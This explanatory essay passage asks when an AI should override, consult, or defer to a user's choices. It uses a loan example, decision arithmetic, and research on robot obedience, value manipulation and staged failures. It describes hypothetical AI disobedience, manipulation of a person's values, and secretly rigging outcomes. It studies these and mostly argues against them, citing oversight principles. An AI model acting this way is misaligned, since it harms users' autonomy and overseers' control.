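A simple calculation shows how sure a learner should be before it acts. Suppose it has watched Mara refuse loan after loan and, going by how common her view is, puts the chance that she is mistaken at 71 per cent. Correcting a real mistake would gain her 10, while overriding a sound conviction would cost her 40. Leaving her alone counts as 0. If p is the chance of a mistake, G the gain and L the loss, then

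value of overriding = pG − (1 − p)L = 0.71 × 10 − 0.29 × 40 = −4.5

So the learner shouldn't override her, although she is probably mistaken. It could also ask her, at a cost c of 1 for her time and annoyance. If her answer is reliable, the learner will act only when she really is mistaken, so

value of asking = pG − c = 0.71 × 10 − 1 = 6.1

Changing the numbers changes the best choice.

| Chance of a mistake | Gain | Loss | Cost of asking | Value of overriding | Value of asking | Best choice |
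|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71% | 10 | 40 | 1 | −4.5 | 6.1 | Ask |
| 71% | 10 | 40 | 8 | −4.5 | −0.9 | Leave her alone |
| 5% | 10 | 40 | 1 | −37.5 | −0.5 | Leave her alone |
| 99% | 10 | 40 | 1 | 9.5 | 8.9 | Override |
| 71% | 10 | 2 | 1 | 6.5 | 6.1 | Override |

With a gain of 10 and a loss of 40, overriding Mara is better than leaving her alone only if the chance of a mistake is above L ÷ (G + L) = 80 per cent. Overriding is better than asking her only if (1 − p)L is less than c, which here means a chance above 97.5 per cent. A learner's estimate might be that high for an obvious typing error in her postcode. The last row could describe a default setting that she can change back with one click.

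But her answer may be unreliable. Suppose that 80 per cent of people who are mistaken recognize their mistake when the learner asks, and 10 per cent of people with sound convictions give in. Asking is then worth 0.71 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.29 × 0.1 × 40 − 1 ≈ 3.5. If the figures are 50 and 30 per cent, asking is worth about −0.9, and the learner should leave her alone. A more persuasive system may therefore have less reason to ask, because more people with sound convictions will give in to it.

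The rule takes the chance of a mistake as given, but that chance varies by population. In one like that of the Jordanian survey, it would be about 10 per cent instead of 71, and asking would gain nothing on average. The rule also puts money and conscience on one scale. Somebody has to set the harm of violating her conscience at 40 rather than 4,000, and a designer who thinks little of her conviction will choose a low number.

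It also assumes that overriding a mistaken person does no harm in itself. If Mara would resent being overridden even after admitting her mistake, and we subtract 1 for that, the value of overriding in the fourth row falls from 9.5 to 8.5 and asking becomes the best choice.

Finally, the rule can't help with moral falsity. If interest is harmless and Mara would still condemn it after any amount of thought, she will sincerely answer that she isn't mistaken. The learner would have to favor its own moral view over hers, with no further evidence from her. The rule also doesn't cover principles that harm other people, where a reason to intervene would be to protect them rather than to correct her.

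### Whether a helpful machine should obey

Mara's assistant would face such decisions repeatedly, and could learn from each order she gave. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a person who knows her own values and a robot that has to infer them from her orders. In each round she gives an order, and the robot either follows it or does something else. Its goal is to do whatever is best by her values.

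They prove that the best possible robot obeys every order if and only if the person is perfectly rational. If she never errs, her latest order is best on every set of values that fits all her orders, so the robot can't improve on it. If she sometimes errs, the robot can use her other orders to recognize a slip. They measure what this is worth to her:

autonomy advantage = average value of what the robot does − average value of what she ordered

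Suppose 90 per cent of someone's orders are the best available and the others cost her £50 each. A robot that had fully learned her values would disobey one order in ten and save her an average of £5 per order. The less rational she is, the more the robot can eventually save her, but the longer it takes to learn her values, because her orders are poorer evidence of what she wants.

This assumes that the robot's model can represent everything she cares about. When Milli and colleagues left some of those things out in simulations, the robot disobeyed more often than it should have, and the person could be worse off than with a robot that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features to the model made the robot more obedient, and the person was still better off than with one that always obeyed. A robot that tracked Mara's money but could not represent interest would have the first problem, and would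 be most confident in overruling her on the choices it modeled worst.

One suggested safeguard is for the robot to obey for a trial period and check whether it would have followed each order after inferring the person's values from that order alone. If it often wouldn't have, its model probably leaves something out, and it should keep obeying.

Suppose Mara can keep her old boiler, take a loan at interest that would leave her £1,600 better off, or take a fee-based loan that would leave her £1,200 better off, and she chooses the fee-based loan. In a model that contains only money, someone who likes money would take the loan at interest, and someone who dislikes it would keep the boiler. No attitude to money makes the fee-based loan best, so her choice suggests that she cares about something else. In simulations with a trial period of ten orders, checking for choices the model can't explain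 helped when features were missing from the model and did no harm when they weren't. But the check would reveal nothing if Mara could only sign or refuse, because the robot could explain a refusal as a dislike of money.

Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but for now should err on the side of obedience.

### Changing the person instead of disobeying her

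Armstrong and Mindermann warn that, by the same argument, a machine that can improve on someone's orders by disobeying them may do even better by taking control of her. In their model, the machine can leave a person's behaviour as it is or replace it with any other policy, perhaps through manipulative advertising, drugs or brain surgery. If she is less than perfectly rational, her behaviour falls short of the best available by her own values, so the machine does better by replacing it. Instead of disobeying Mara's orders, it could make her give different ones.

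Even a perfectly rational person isn't safe. Suppose Mara's life scores 0.600 by her real values, on a scale where 1 is the most possible. The machine could make her want something trivially easy, such as to live almost exactly as she does now but salute the boiler every morning. This life scores 1 by her new values and 0.598 by her old ones. If the machine gives a 1 per cent chance to the idea that the new values would then be her true ones, it expects

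0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.598 ≈ 0.602

which is slightly better than leaving her alone. It is almost certain that it would be making her life worse, but it can choose the new values so that they are very easy to satisfy.

Armstrong and Mindermann say that their model cannot yet represent self-determination or mental integrity. One remedy is to add these to what Mara values. But the machine would then trade them off against other things at some rate, which it would have to infer from behaviour that is compatible with any rate.

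A designer could instead forbid the machine to manipulate Mara. That seems safer, but someone has to define manipulation, and honest advertisements also change what people do. The model is little help here because it has no natural default. By its definition, a machine that merely fails to make Mara perfectly rational also overrides her values.

### Causing failures on purpose

A learner might interfere with someone just to find out whether she is mistaken. Biechy and colleagues test for confirmation bias by making an option fail repeatedly, which means that people without the bias also have to go through these failures. In one of their simulations, an unbiased user suffered an average of 16.1 forced failures when the system dictated her choices, and 9.6 when she chose freely and the system could only make her choices fail.

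If 50 of 1,000 users were biased, even the gentler version would impose about 9,100 failures on the other 950. Those 950 would get nothing in return, so this version fails Ahlstrom-Vij's first test. The biased users might not benefit either, because detecting a bias doesn't correct it.

Asking permission would make the test less paternalistic but could ruin it. Someone who knows that the system may be staging failures has good reason to ignore them, and the system might then classify her as biased. Medical researchers deal with a similar problem by telling patients that some of them will receive a placebo, but not which ones. The system could likewise invite people to play a game and tell them that some rounds are rigged, but not which ones.

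Biechy and colleagues accept tests only when people have agreed to them, the stakes are low, and those people can check the counter-evidence. They also want researchers to allow for users who persist because they are right, and to separate real changes of belief from tiredness, annoyance and distrust.

Anything harsher would be hard to justify. Suppose the learner secretly made every fee-based loan fall through to see whether Mara would turn to one at interest. She could spend a winter without proper heating, and the learner would find out very little, because she would probably keep refusing whether she acted from conviction or from panic.

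### What companies' rules allow

Under the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses to train its Claude models, Claude should respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. If someone wants help with something legal that endangers only herself, Claude should weigh her welfare against her autonomy and generally favour her autonomy. It may voice concerns, but it should not exploit psychological weaknesses or otherwise bypass a person's reason. If Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, that is a warning sign. For example, Claude could comfortably tell Mara why it was showing her the repayment schedule, but it would not be comfortable telling her why it was calling the interest a fee.

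The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec takes a similar position. If a user's request seems to conflict with her longer-term goals, the model should point this out briefly and respectfully, then accept her decision. It should not steer her towards its own agenda, including by leaving out relevant facts.

Anthropic also asks Claude to put safety, which means not undermining appropriate human oversight, above its own ethical judgment when the two conflict. The company reasons that current models may be mistaken or have flawed values without knowing it. Milli and colleagues favoured obedience for a similar reason, since a robot whose model is missing something can't rely on its own judgment that it knows better.

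Under the constitution, Claude should offer balanced information on contested political and moral questions and by default keep its opinions to itself. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so, even if the answer is unwelcome. So it should tell Mara plainly that her debt won't double, and present the arguments on both sides if she asks whether interest is wrong. If she hears this and still wants help keeping the old boiler running, Claude should help her.
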